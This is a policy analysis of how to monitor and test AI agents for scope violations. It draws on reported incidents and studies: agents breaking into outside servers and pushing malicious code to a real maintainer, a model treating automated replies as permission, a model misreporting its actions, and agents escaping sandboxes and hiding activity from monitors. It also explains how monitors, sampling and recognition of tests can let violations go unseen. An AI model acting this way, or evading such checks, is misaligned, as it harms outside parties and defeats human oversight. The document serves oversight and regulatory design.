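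The figure of 100 organizations does not show how often violations occur. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, which counts as one organization, while a single run can reach several organizations. To establish a rate, OpenAI would have to publish the number of runs that exceeded their scope, the number of runs it searched, and an estimate of how many violations the search missed.

Old records are also useful only if they are complete. In a notice on its status page, OpenAI (2026) describes an unrelated failure that began in November 2025, when an error during a software change caused one of its services to stop publishing some of the audit logs that business customers rely on. A second fault had disrupted the monitoring of those logs, and the company had no alarm for a drop in the number of logs. It discovered the gap in February 2026 after a customer complained. These logs didn't cover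 agents in training, but the same could happen to logs that do. A developer could then mistake missing records for an absence of violations, because a monitor that receives no records raises no alarms.

### What a monitor reads

In the Medicare case, a log of network traffic would list the addresses that the agent's machine contacted, the times, and the amount of data. It would have shown a visit to a public statistics portal, where the agent was supposed to look. Network logs are good for detecting contact with a forbidden address, but the agent broke in through the portal's public page. Logs also show less when an agent uses an intermediary. A basic log of the traffic that agents sent through urlquery.net would have shown only that service, not the university or agency the agents reached through it.

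A record of tool actions contains each command and web request, and the reply to each. In this case, the agent's instructions to the server and its creation of a file on a government machine would have stood out. Such a record is probably the most useful evidence of what an agent did, provided that the agent cannot alter it.

The model's written reasoning, the text it produces before it acts, may show that it recognized the portal's refusal and was looking for a way around it. Without this text, a reviewer may find it hard to tell an attempted break-in from a badly formed request.

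Automatic rules can check these records first, for example by flagging any attempt to write a file to an outside server. A second AI model can then read the run and score how likely it is to contain a violation. Staff choose the score that sets off an alarm, and when one goes off, a person examines the run and decides what to do. Lowering that score catches more violations but also flags more harmless runs.

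According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, monitoring adds about 20 per cent to OpenAI's computing needs during development. A developer under commercial pressure could save money by checking only a sample of runs. With violations as rare as these seem to be, a 10 per cent random sample would miss nine out of ten of them, even if the monitor made no mistakes on the runs it checked.

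### Checks before an action, during a run and months later

A check before each action holds the agent's command until the monitor approves it. This is the only one of the three options that could have kept the agent out of the Medicare server. But it slows every step, and the monitor has to judge an action before seeing what it leads to. For example, a request for a list of files may be a normal part of research or the start of a break-in.

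Monitoring during a run follows the agent's sequence of actions as they happen. Several refused requests followed by an unusual one are more suspicious than any of them alone. The monitor can then pause the agent, although some damage may already have been done. Based on the times in the tabled documents, the break-in took place within about an hour, so a check at the end of each day would have come too late to stop it but could still have produced a warning almost eight weeks earlier.

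Someone must also decide whether a paused run may continue. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI has a monitor for long sessions that lets the user review the case and decide. This works for many mistakes, such as an agent about to delete the user's own files. It protects third parties poorly, because the user may want the missing figures and cannot give permission on the website owner's behalf. The developer should decide in cases of suspected access to someone else's system.

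A search months later is too late to stop the access, but investigators can see the whole run and look for methods they have learned about from other incidents.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare activity and alerted staff for urgent review. It has also blocked live internet access in these research environments and now gives agents stored copies of web pages. This protects websites better than monitoring does, because an agent can't break into a server through a stored copy of its pages. Monitoring would still be worthwhile in these environments, because an attempted break-in would reveal the model's behaviour without harming anyone outside. Customers' agents often need the live web, so stored copies can't replace monitoring after release.

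### How far written reasoning can be trusted

A model's written reasoning may leave out a step that affects its next action, or express it too briefly for a monitor to understand. Training can make this worse. If a developer penalizes a model whenever its reasoning mentions a forbidden plan, the model may learn to avoid the plan, but it may also learn to carry it out without mentioning it. The monitor would raise fewer alarms in either case.

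In September 2026 OpenAI stated that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, had become harder to monitor.

A detection rate measured on one model may therefore overestimate detection for its successor, even if the monitor has not changed. Developers should remeasure the rate for each new model, both with the written reasoning and with the tool actions alone. If the rate falls sharply without the reasoning, the monitor depends heavily on what the model writes.

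### How many alarms and how many reviewers

Suppose a developer's agents complete a million runs a day and one in 100,000 violates its scope. A monitor with a 90 per cent detection rate catches nine of the ten violations. If its false-alarm rate is 0.1 per cent, it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless runs. At 15 minutes per alarm, staff need about 252 hours to review a day's alarms, which requires 32 people on eight-hour shifts. Covering weekends too would take about 44 employees working 40 hours a week.

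All these numbers are invented for illustration. The next table changes one of them at a time and rounds the number of reviewers up.

| Change | Violations caught per day | False alarms per day | Reviewers per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 10 | 1,000 | 32 |
| Detection rate of 99% | 9.9 of 10 | 1,000 | 32 |
| False-alarm rate of 1% | 9 of 10 | 10,000 | 313 |
| False-alarm rate of 0.01% | 9 of 10 | 100 | 4 |
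| One violation per 10,000 runs | 90 of 100 | 1,000 | 35 |
| Five minutes per alarm | 9 of 10 | 1,000 | 11 |
| Ten million runs a day | 90 of 100 | 10,000 | 316 |

The workload depends almost entirely on the number of runs, the false-alarm rate and the time per alarm. The detection rate barely affects it, because so few of the alarms are real violations. A developer may therefore be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive, which would save a lot of work by reducing false alarms but let a few violations go unnoticed.

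A second monitor can reduce the number of false alarms while still catching most violations. Suppose the first catches 95 per cent of violations but flags 1 per cent of harmless runs, about 10,000 a day. A slower and more expensive model then rereads only the flagged runs, keeps 95 per cent of the real violations and dismisses 90 per cent of the false alarms. Together they catch about nine violations in ten and leave about 1,000 false alarms a day. The calculation assumes that the two models' mistakes are unrelated, but two versions of the same model could easily miss the same violations.

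Reviewers make mistakes too. In the basic example, each reviewer handles about 32 alarms a day and sees a real violation roughly every three and a half working days. If tired reviewers dismissed one real violation in ten, the overall detection rate would drop from 90 to 81 per cent. A law should therefore apply its required detection rate to the whole process, including human review.

### How to measure a detection rate

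OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the Medicare break-in, but it gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate with that claim. Outsiders therefore can't tell from it how many violations the company misses or how many alarms its staff face.

Staff can't measure the detection rate from normal operation either, because they don't know how many violations the monitor missed. In the example, the monitor misses one violation a day among almost a million runs that raised no alarm. If staff read 10,000 of those runs at random, they would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

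The practical method is for testers to plant runs that they know contain unauthorized access, without telling the reviewers, and count how many set off an alarm and lead to the right response. If the process catches 90 of 100 planted cases, the true rate for cases of that kind probably lies between about 83 and 94 per cent. The planted cases would have to include different methods, such as using an exposed key, going through an outside service, or sending instructions through a public page. Using only obvious attacks would make the process look better than it is.

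### What a monitoring duty would have to specify

A law that simply told developers to monitor their agents would leave most of these choices to them. It would need to settle at least the following points, some of which a regulator could update as models change:

- The duty would cover training and internal testing as well as released products, and would state what share of runs the developer must check. For agents with live internet access, the share should be all of them.
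- Developers would record network traffic, tool actions and written reasoning, store the records where agents cannot change them, and set an alarm for missing records. They would keep the records for at least a year, since OpenAI's search, which began in July 2026, goes back to November 2025.
- The law would say which actions the monitor must check before they happen and which it may check during the run. Writing to an outside server or using a credential that the agent found would belong in the first group.
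- It would set a minimum detection rate, measured with planted violations for each new model, and require the developer to publish the false-alarm rate and the number of reviewers alongside it.
- A named person would have the authority to stop a run, and a time limit would apply to reviewing each alarm.
- The developer would report suspected access and serious failed attempts, as well as confirmed break-ins, and correct the report as it learned more. Each government would provide a contact point that staff watch day and night, because even a prompt report can sit unread in a public inbox.

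## UK government tests of whether models stay within permitted targets

Monitoring detects a violation only after an agent has begun it. A behaviour test should give developers and regulators some idea, before release, of how often to expect violations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published two studies in 2026 that quantified how often violations occur. The first reported an accident during a capability test in July. AISI then used what it learned to build a behaviour test, which it ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release.

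### Nineteen actions on the live internet

In July AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent looks for a protected piece of data. It tested seven models in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. Staff also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking.

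Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, and a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting harm, but concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

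AISI counted each distinct action outside the scope of the test, whether or not it succeeded. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so the number of runs is a better guide to frequency than the number of actions.

According to OpenAI's account of the tests, AISI's prompt named the networks that agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but gave no rules for using the internet. AISI had not thought such rules necessary for models trained to behave as their developers intend. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within its scope. This probably made violations more likely, but agents also committed violations in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

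AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI is now adding live monitoring and will require staff to justify internet access. A duty that bound only developers would not have applied here, because AISI was running the test. Any law that requires outside tests should hold testers to the same rules on isolation and live monitoring as developers.

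### One hundred simulated scenarios

In the second study, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent is given a difficult hacking challenge and a list of permitted networks. Most scenarios open with a summary of the agent's supposed earlier attempts, all of which failed. Internet access seems to be available by accident, but there is no real network. Another AI model, usually Claude Opus 5, makes up the reply to every command, including replies from outside websites and people.

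AISI ran each scenario five times, with up to 200 turns per run. It sorted the agents' conduct into five stages, from looking into an outside party to trying to deliver malicious code to it. The first two stages affect nobody outside the permitted networks. AISI treats the other three as having unsanctioned effects, but its headline figure covers only runs that reached the most severe stage, attempted delivery. GPT-6 Astra reached that stage in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. Some runs ran out of turns at an earlier stage, so longer runs might have produced higher figures.

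The gap between Astra and Sol is very unlikely to be due to chance. Five runs of each of 100 scenarios would make 500 runs per model, though repeats of the same scenario tend to give similar results. Even if five repeats of a scenario provided no more information than one, the 95 per cent intervals would be about 21 to 39 per cent for Astra and 3 to 13 per cent for Sol.

Clearer instructions made a large difference. AISI took the ten scenarios in which Astra had most often gone out of scope in early testing and added one sentence: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Attempted deliveries fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The sentence is easy to add, and every developer should probably use something like it, but a violation in about one run out of 12 is far too many for an agent with real internet access.

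In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 per cent of runs. The test software always sent the same automatic reply, telling the agent to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as approval in 44 per cent of runs, sometimes after stating in its reasoning that no human had written it. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Souly and colleagues note that such replies are standard in tests of autonomous agents, so the setup is realistic. But it can't show whether Astra would have obeyed a clear refusal.

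OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) ranks the two models the other way round, stating that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both findings could be correct, because AISI used very hard hacking challenges and OpenAI used its staff's coding work. A model may behave better in everyday work and worse when it is stuck. A law that required only a single score for staying within scope would let a developer choose the kind of task on which its model scores better.

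OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Its system card included results from an early version of AISI's test, but AISI did not publish its full results until 28 September, when customers had been using the model for more than three weeks.

### Tests without classifiers

AISI switched off the classifiers in both studies, so its figures do not measure how often the released product would attack an outside target. Souly and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have blocked much of this behaviour, but they did not measure how much. Astra's 29.2 per cent would fall to about 0.3 per cent if the classifiers stopped 99 of every 100 such attempts, and to about 15 per cent if they stopped half.

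The rate without classifiers still matters for a duty that covers internal use, because developers switch off safeguards for their own hacking tests. It also shows how much the model's results depend on the classifiers. If testers kept the classifiers on throughout, a model that often attempted attacks could score as well as one that rarely did, and the difference would appear only when the classifiers failed.

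### What 10 runs in 122 can prove

Ten runs in 122 is 8.2 per cent. If the runs were independent, true rates from roughly 4.5 to 14.4 per cent (the 95 per cent confidence interval) would fit this result reasonably well. But the figure combines seven models that behaved differently, as this breakdown of AISI's counts shows.

| Models | Runs | Runs with violations | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
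| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4–35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–14.5% |
| The other five together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8.0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5–14.4% |

The zero in the third row is weak evidence of good behaviour because the other five models averaged about nine runs each. A model that violates its scope in more than a quarter of its runs would still have no violations in nine runs about one time in 20.

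The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and accounts that others could reuse, and later agents found and used them. A violation in one run could therefore lead to violations in others, which makes the real uncertainty wider than the table suggests. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

### How many clean runs a claim needs

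If a model completes *n* runs without a violation, the test rules out only violation rates above about 3/*n*. A developer that claims fewer than one violation in 10,000 runs therefore needs about 30,000 runs with no violations. A model with a true rate of one in 10,000 would average about three violations in 30,000 runs, and would have only a 1 in 20 chance of committing none.

A test that allows no violations also fails many good models. A model with a violation rate of one in 100,000 runs, a tenth of the maximum allowed, would still have about a 25 per cent chance of committing at least one violation in 30,000 runs. Allowing a few violations and requiring more runs solves this problem. The table gives the approximate number of runs needed for the same 95 per cent confidence.

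| Rate to rule out | With no violations | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 780 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 7,800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 78,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 780,000 |

If the regulator required 78,000 runs and accepted up to three violations, the model with a rate of one in 100,000 would pass about 99 per cent of the time, while a model with a rate of one in 10,000 would still fail 95 per cent of the time. The testers must fix the number of runs in advance, because a developer that could keep testing until its record looked good enough would eventually pass with a worse model.

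AISI has released a tool that stops a test once its estimates are precise or stable enough. This saves money when measuring common behaviours. For rare violations, the tool would need a strict setting, because results from a few hundred runs without a violation look stable but rule out only rates above about 1 per cent.

Repeating scenarios also weakens the evidence from a test. If each scenario is run *m* times and the results of those runs have a correlation of *r*, then *n* runs provide about as much evidence as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent runs. If AISI's five repeats had a correlation of 0.5, 500 runs would be equivalent to about 167 independent ones. A clean result would then rule out rates above 1.8 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent for 500 different scenarios. Testers should therefore spend their budget on new scenarios before repeats.

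Large tests are expensive but affordable for a frontier developer. In December, AISI published a capability test in which GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-defended simulated network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 per run for the newer model and $429 per solved run for the older one. At those prices, 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million with the newer model or $13 million with the older one. The lower figure is about the cost of ten days of OpenAI's search through its old records. Simulated scenarios would add the cost of the model that plays the outside world, while runs on simpler tasks would be much shorter.

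### Whether the tests resemble real use

The 3/*n* limit holds only for the mix of tasks in the test, which can differ greatly from the mix in real use. Suppose that 95 per cent of an agent's real tasks are easy, with one violation in 100,000 runs, and 5 per cent are hard, with one in 100. Its overall violation rate is about one in 2,000. A developer that tested only the easy tasks would probably see no violations in 30,000 runs and would claim a rate below one in 10,000, when the true rate was about five times that.

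AISI's scenarios have the opposite bias, because its researchers wrote them to provoke this behaviour and nearly all customers give their agents easier and more ordinary work. The 29.2 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that Astra will do this under pressure, but a poor estimate of how often it happens in daily use.

In a follow-up that autumn, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind, again without classifiers. They also examined why models sometimes did not go through with an attack. The reasons come from the models' written reasoning and are only indicative.

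| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main stated reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
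| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Two models scored zero, apparently for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because an attack would be out of scope or harmful, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it found no workable route. GPT-5.5 might therefore violate its scope more often where doing so is easier, and a more capable successor might overcome the same practical barriers. A regulator would therefore need to know why a model stayed in scope, as well as how often it did.

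### Models that recognize a test

Another possible explanation for the newest Claude models' low rates is that they recognized the tests. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported in September 2025 that models sometimes recognized tests and behaved better when they did. AISI's results suggest that recognition has become a larger problem since then.

A test may overestimate how often a model would attack real targets if the model concludes that its surroundings are simulated and an attack would hurt nobody. The test underestimates the rate if the model behaves better than usual because it concludes that someone is checking its conduct.

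Astra is the clearest case of the first kind. In 89 per cent of its runs, it stated in its reasoning that the replies to its commands were fabricated, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10 per cent for the other models. Some of Astra's violations might therefore not occur outside a simulation. Souly and colleagues still consider the behaviour worrying, because Astra also attacked targets it had described as probably real. Astra also sometimes gave false reasons for its doubts. In one run, it dismissed a code as fake for having 63 characters, when the code had the correct 64.

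The second kind affects the comparison between Claude models. The possibility of a behaviour test came up in only 2 per cent of Mythos 5's runs, but much more often in those of its successors, which had far fewer violations. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at spotting the test. Developers could therefore reduce the measured violation rate without making their models safer in real use.

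Models also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of an exercise, as Mythos 5 did in July. Järviniemi and colleagues reconstructed the July run with simulated replies and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 continued its attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. They conclude that Mythos 5 tended to reason its way to whatever allowed it to continue the task. They therefore advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation.

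Asking a model about its conduct is a poor substitute for watching it, so a developer should not be able to meet a testing duty with a questionnaire. Six of the seven models in the reconstruction often kept attacking in situations where they said, when asked separately, that doing so would harm real people. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models.

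### Specifying a behaviour test

Few tests of scope violations have been published, and most concern hacking. On 21 July, a week before it discovered its own incident, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability tests. Järviniemi and colleagues offer no evidence on whether their findings extend to other kinds of work. So none of these studies would show how often an agent breaks into a statistics portal while researching medicine spending. A legal test would need ordinary tasks like that as well as hacking challenges, in proportions close to those in the developer's usage records. It should also include a stated share of tasks that the agent cannot complete within its scope, since agents seem more likely to commit violations when they are stuck. Some scenarios should stay secret from the developer, so that it cannot train the model to pass them.

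The agent should have the same browser, command line, other tools and time limit as in real use. The test should simulate the outside world, with no route to the real internet. When an agent asks for permission to leave its scope, it should receive a clear refusal in some runs and, in others, the automatic message that unattended agents usually receive. Half of the runs could use the developer's normal instructions and half an explicit statement that everything unlisted is forbidden.

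Testers need to define what counts as a violation before the first run. AISI's five stages are a good template, provided that testers report each stage separately and count failed attempts. AISI used AI models to grade its runs and had people check that the grades matched their own judgement. A regulator should also require this check.

The regulator would set the violation rate that the test must rule out, the number of scenarios, how many times each is repeated, and how many violations a model may commit and still pass. Testers would run the whole set with safeguards off and again with them on. They would also report how often the model recognized the simulation or the purpose of the test, and give a separate violation rate for runs in which it recognized neither. This would only partly correct for the effect of recognition, since a model can recognize a test without stating so in its output.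 Comparing the results with violations found by monitoring real use would provide a further check.

A test result should apply only to the model version and setup tested. Neither of AISI's simulated studies included GPT-6.2 Astra. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the model completed all 12 of its runs in the capability test that AISI reported in December. However, AISI had told it to break in and had turned the internet off, so those runs show that it is good at hacking but not whether it stays within permitted targets.

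A new model should go through the full test, and so should an existing model after further training. For a change to the instructions, tools or safeguards, a smaller test may be enough at first. About 300 runs without a violation would rule out a violation rate above 1 per cent, so the smaller test would catch a change as large as the one AISI produced with a single sentence. If any run contained a violation, the developer would have to repeat the full test before using the new setup.

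## OpenAI's training pauses and its proposal for safety cases

Tests and alarms reduce the danger only if people stop work in response. Between July and November 2026, OpenAI stopped or postponed parts of its work several times under its own policies. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements such as California's, covers the models it has released and only some that it uses internally. Its older Preparedness Framework also contains internal practices that go beyond the law, according to OpenAI (2026). The pauses therefore show how OpenAI handled risky training when the decision was largely its own.

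### The pauses from July to October

OpenAI had already restricted one model before it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff using a model built for long tasks saw failures that the existing tests had missed. The company paused their access, wrote new tests, began monitoring whole runs and then restored limited access.

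After the attack came to light, OpenAI went through its research clusters and stopped all frontier-model runs that could execute code or use a tool with internet access, then reviewed them one by one. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold.

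Besides the attack, OpenAI cited early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and a White House official said the company had told the government voluntarily. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted the large run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements, while still holding back some smaller experiments.

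Outsiders can't tell how much work the August pause stopped. The phrase "latest models intended for deployment" seems to exclude research models, and OpenAI has acknowledged that the pause did not halt all research. A law that let a regulator order a pause would have to define the pause by the training runs that must stop or by the computing power those runs use.

On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, a configuration error gave a research model in training limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese report on one of OpenAI's posts. The agent reached a public chatbot, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report. OpenAI had designed its August controls so that no single compromise would open a path to the internet. Either the controls were not yet in place in this environment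 or they did not cover this kind of mistake.

OpenAI responded with a wider pause that covered reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, but the company did not announce the restart until 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported.

OpenAI's evidence for restarting training came from an exercise in which teams of its own agents tried to break out of the research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. The company said in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns* that it "did not find a route to the internet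 that agents could trivially exploit" while also hiding their activity from its monitors.

The exercise is more credible because it found serious flaws, since a clean result might only have meant that the agents hadn't tried hard. But its conclusion leaves open whether agents could get out with effort, and a training run that lasts for weeks gives them many more attempts than a short exercise. The assurance about hidden activity is also hard to check. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told them that it had since patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

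### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more inclined to continue tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the interview and adds that OpenAI described this model as a separate case from those it had paused.

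This is close to what a legal testing duty would aim for, because internal tests found that a model exceeded its scope and the developer held it back. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do when safety and profit conflict, because an assistant that acts without permission and misreports its actions is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. The decision would be harder if customers liked the model and it exceeded its scope once in 10,000 runs.

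OpenAI's decision also concerned only the release. The company hopes to train future models from the same base model.

### A safety case for one training run

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which is a written, evidence-backed argument that an activity is acceptably safe in stated conditions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries and defines it in terms of deploying a system, whereas OpenAI applies it earlier, to training. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each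 new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before.

The skeleton below shows what a safety case for a single run might look like. It follows the three technical areas in OpenAI's guidelines, but the wording and the choice of evidence are illustrative.

| Part | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run | No agent will reach a system outside the training environment | The three claims below, taken together |
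| Alignment training | The model rarely tries to leave | Staff have reviewed the training tasks for loopholes; the latest version passes behaviour tests and seldom recognizes them as tests |
| Containment | If it tries, it almost always fails | The latest version has attacked the environment and staff have closed the gaps; the isolation check passed |
| Monitoring | If it gets past the barrier, the monitor halts it before it contacts anyone | The detection rate on planted violations; recorded response times |
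| Condition for stopping | Staff pause the run if an agent reaches an outside address, if they can't dismiss an urgent alarm in 30 minutes, or if a new finding undermines any claim above | Records of practice stops |

To see how the claims combine, suppose, using invented numbers, that agents attempt ten million tasks during the run and try to leave in one of every 10,000, which makes 1,000 attempts. If containment stops 999 in 1,000, about one gets through. If the monitor halts nine in ten of those that get through, the expected number of outside contacts is 0.1, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.1), or nearly 10 per cent. The top claim should then say that there is about a 10 per cent chance that an agent will reach an outside system, and somebody has to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

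The calculation also assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, which was false in the Hugging Face case. If an agent finds a way out halfway through the run and shares it, the remaining 500 attempts can all use it, and the monitor would miss about 50 of them. A safety case that multiplies three small probabilities without considering how the failures might occur together will look far stronger than it is.

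A safety case depends just as much on which evidence it cites. Before Astra's release, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its task. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went for the targets in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. This result alone would strongly support the claim that Astra rarely tries to leave, but AISI's figure for the same model was 29.2 per cent, so a safety case that cited only OpenAI's test would have seriously misled its readers.

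OpenAI's guidelines include a partial remedy. Someone from another team would write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case and separately estimates the risk, and the training team would have to answer it. The case would then go to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom could veto the run. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, is the source for these details. Safety would also count in the performance reviews of the leaders responsible for a run.

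### What a law could take from the proposal

A regulator could check several parts of this process from records, without deciding whether the argument itself is right:

- The developer wrote the case before the run, and the file contains the dissenting report, the reply and the decision of each leader with a veto.
- The developer stored the agents' transcripts where nobody could alter them. OpenAI suggests storage that allows each record to be written only once, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains.
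- The run paused automatically when staff missed the time limit for an urgent alarm.
- The developer promptly told outsiders whom an incident had affected, and published its findings when the investigation ended.
- It can list everything it used a misaligned model for, such as producing training data or grading other models, so that it can undo the effects. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* includes this among the recommendations.

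The company's leaders would use their own judgement to decide the rest, including how much risk is acceptable, which alarms are urgent, whether a new flaw invalidates the safety case and when a paused run may resume. A regulator could replace some of these decisions with numerical limits, such as a minimum detection rate, but it is hard to see how a statute could define in advance when an argument is convincing.

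Under OpenAI's September guidelines, a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alarm in time. That rule would not have helped on 27 June, when OpenAI's responders answered the alarm but let the run continue. Under the August rule, staff are expected to pause a run unless they can establish that the alarm is false. Lawmakers should copy that version because it would have been more likely to stop the June run.

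Lawmakers would also have to widen the coverage. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines apply to reinforcement learning but not to the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, so a law that required a safety case only for training might not have covered the best-known incident of the year.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. An internal advisory group "may" review OpenAI's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. A legal duty would have to specify when this review and oversight are mandatory.

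### Anthropic's pauses and its six-week delay

Just before OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks. It had also paused outside cybersecurity tests of those models and, briefly, its own tests. This was compatible with its earlier statement because Anthropic stopped certain kinds of task, not whole training runs. But anyone comparing the companies by their mid-August announcements would probably have underestimated how much Anthropic had stopped.

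Anthropic resumed reinforcement learning gradually. It first built a monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It then restarted most training but kept some risky environments closed until staff could review them by hand. Outside testers must now check the isolation before every evaluation, have the model try to escape under supervision, and confirm that each task has a solution. OpenAI also had a problem with unsolvable tasks in ExploitGym.

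The post also contains some of the best available evidence for the alignment part of a safety case. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organizations' systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's released models behaved nearly as badly. Flawed training tasks can therefore produce the behaviour that mandatory testing is meant to catch, although Anthropic doesn't claim that they are the only cause.

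Finding such flaws is difficult even for a company that looks for them. In April Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems. It admits that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. It had been producing environments faster than its systems could vet them.

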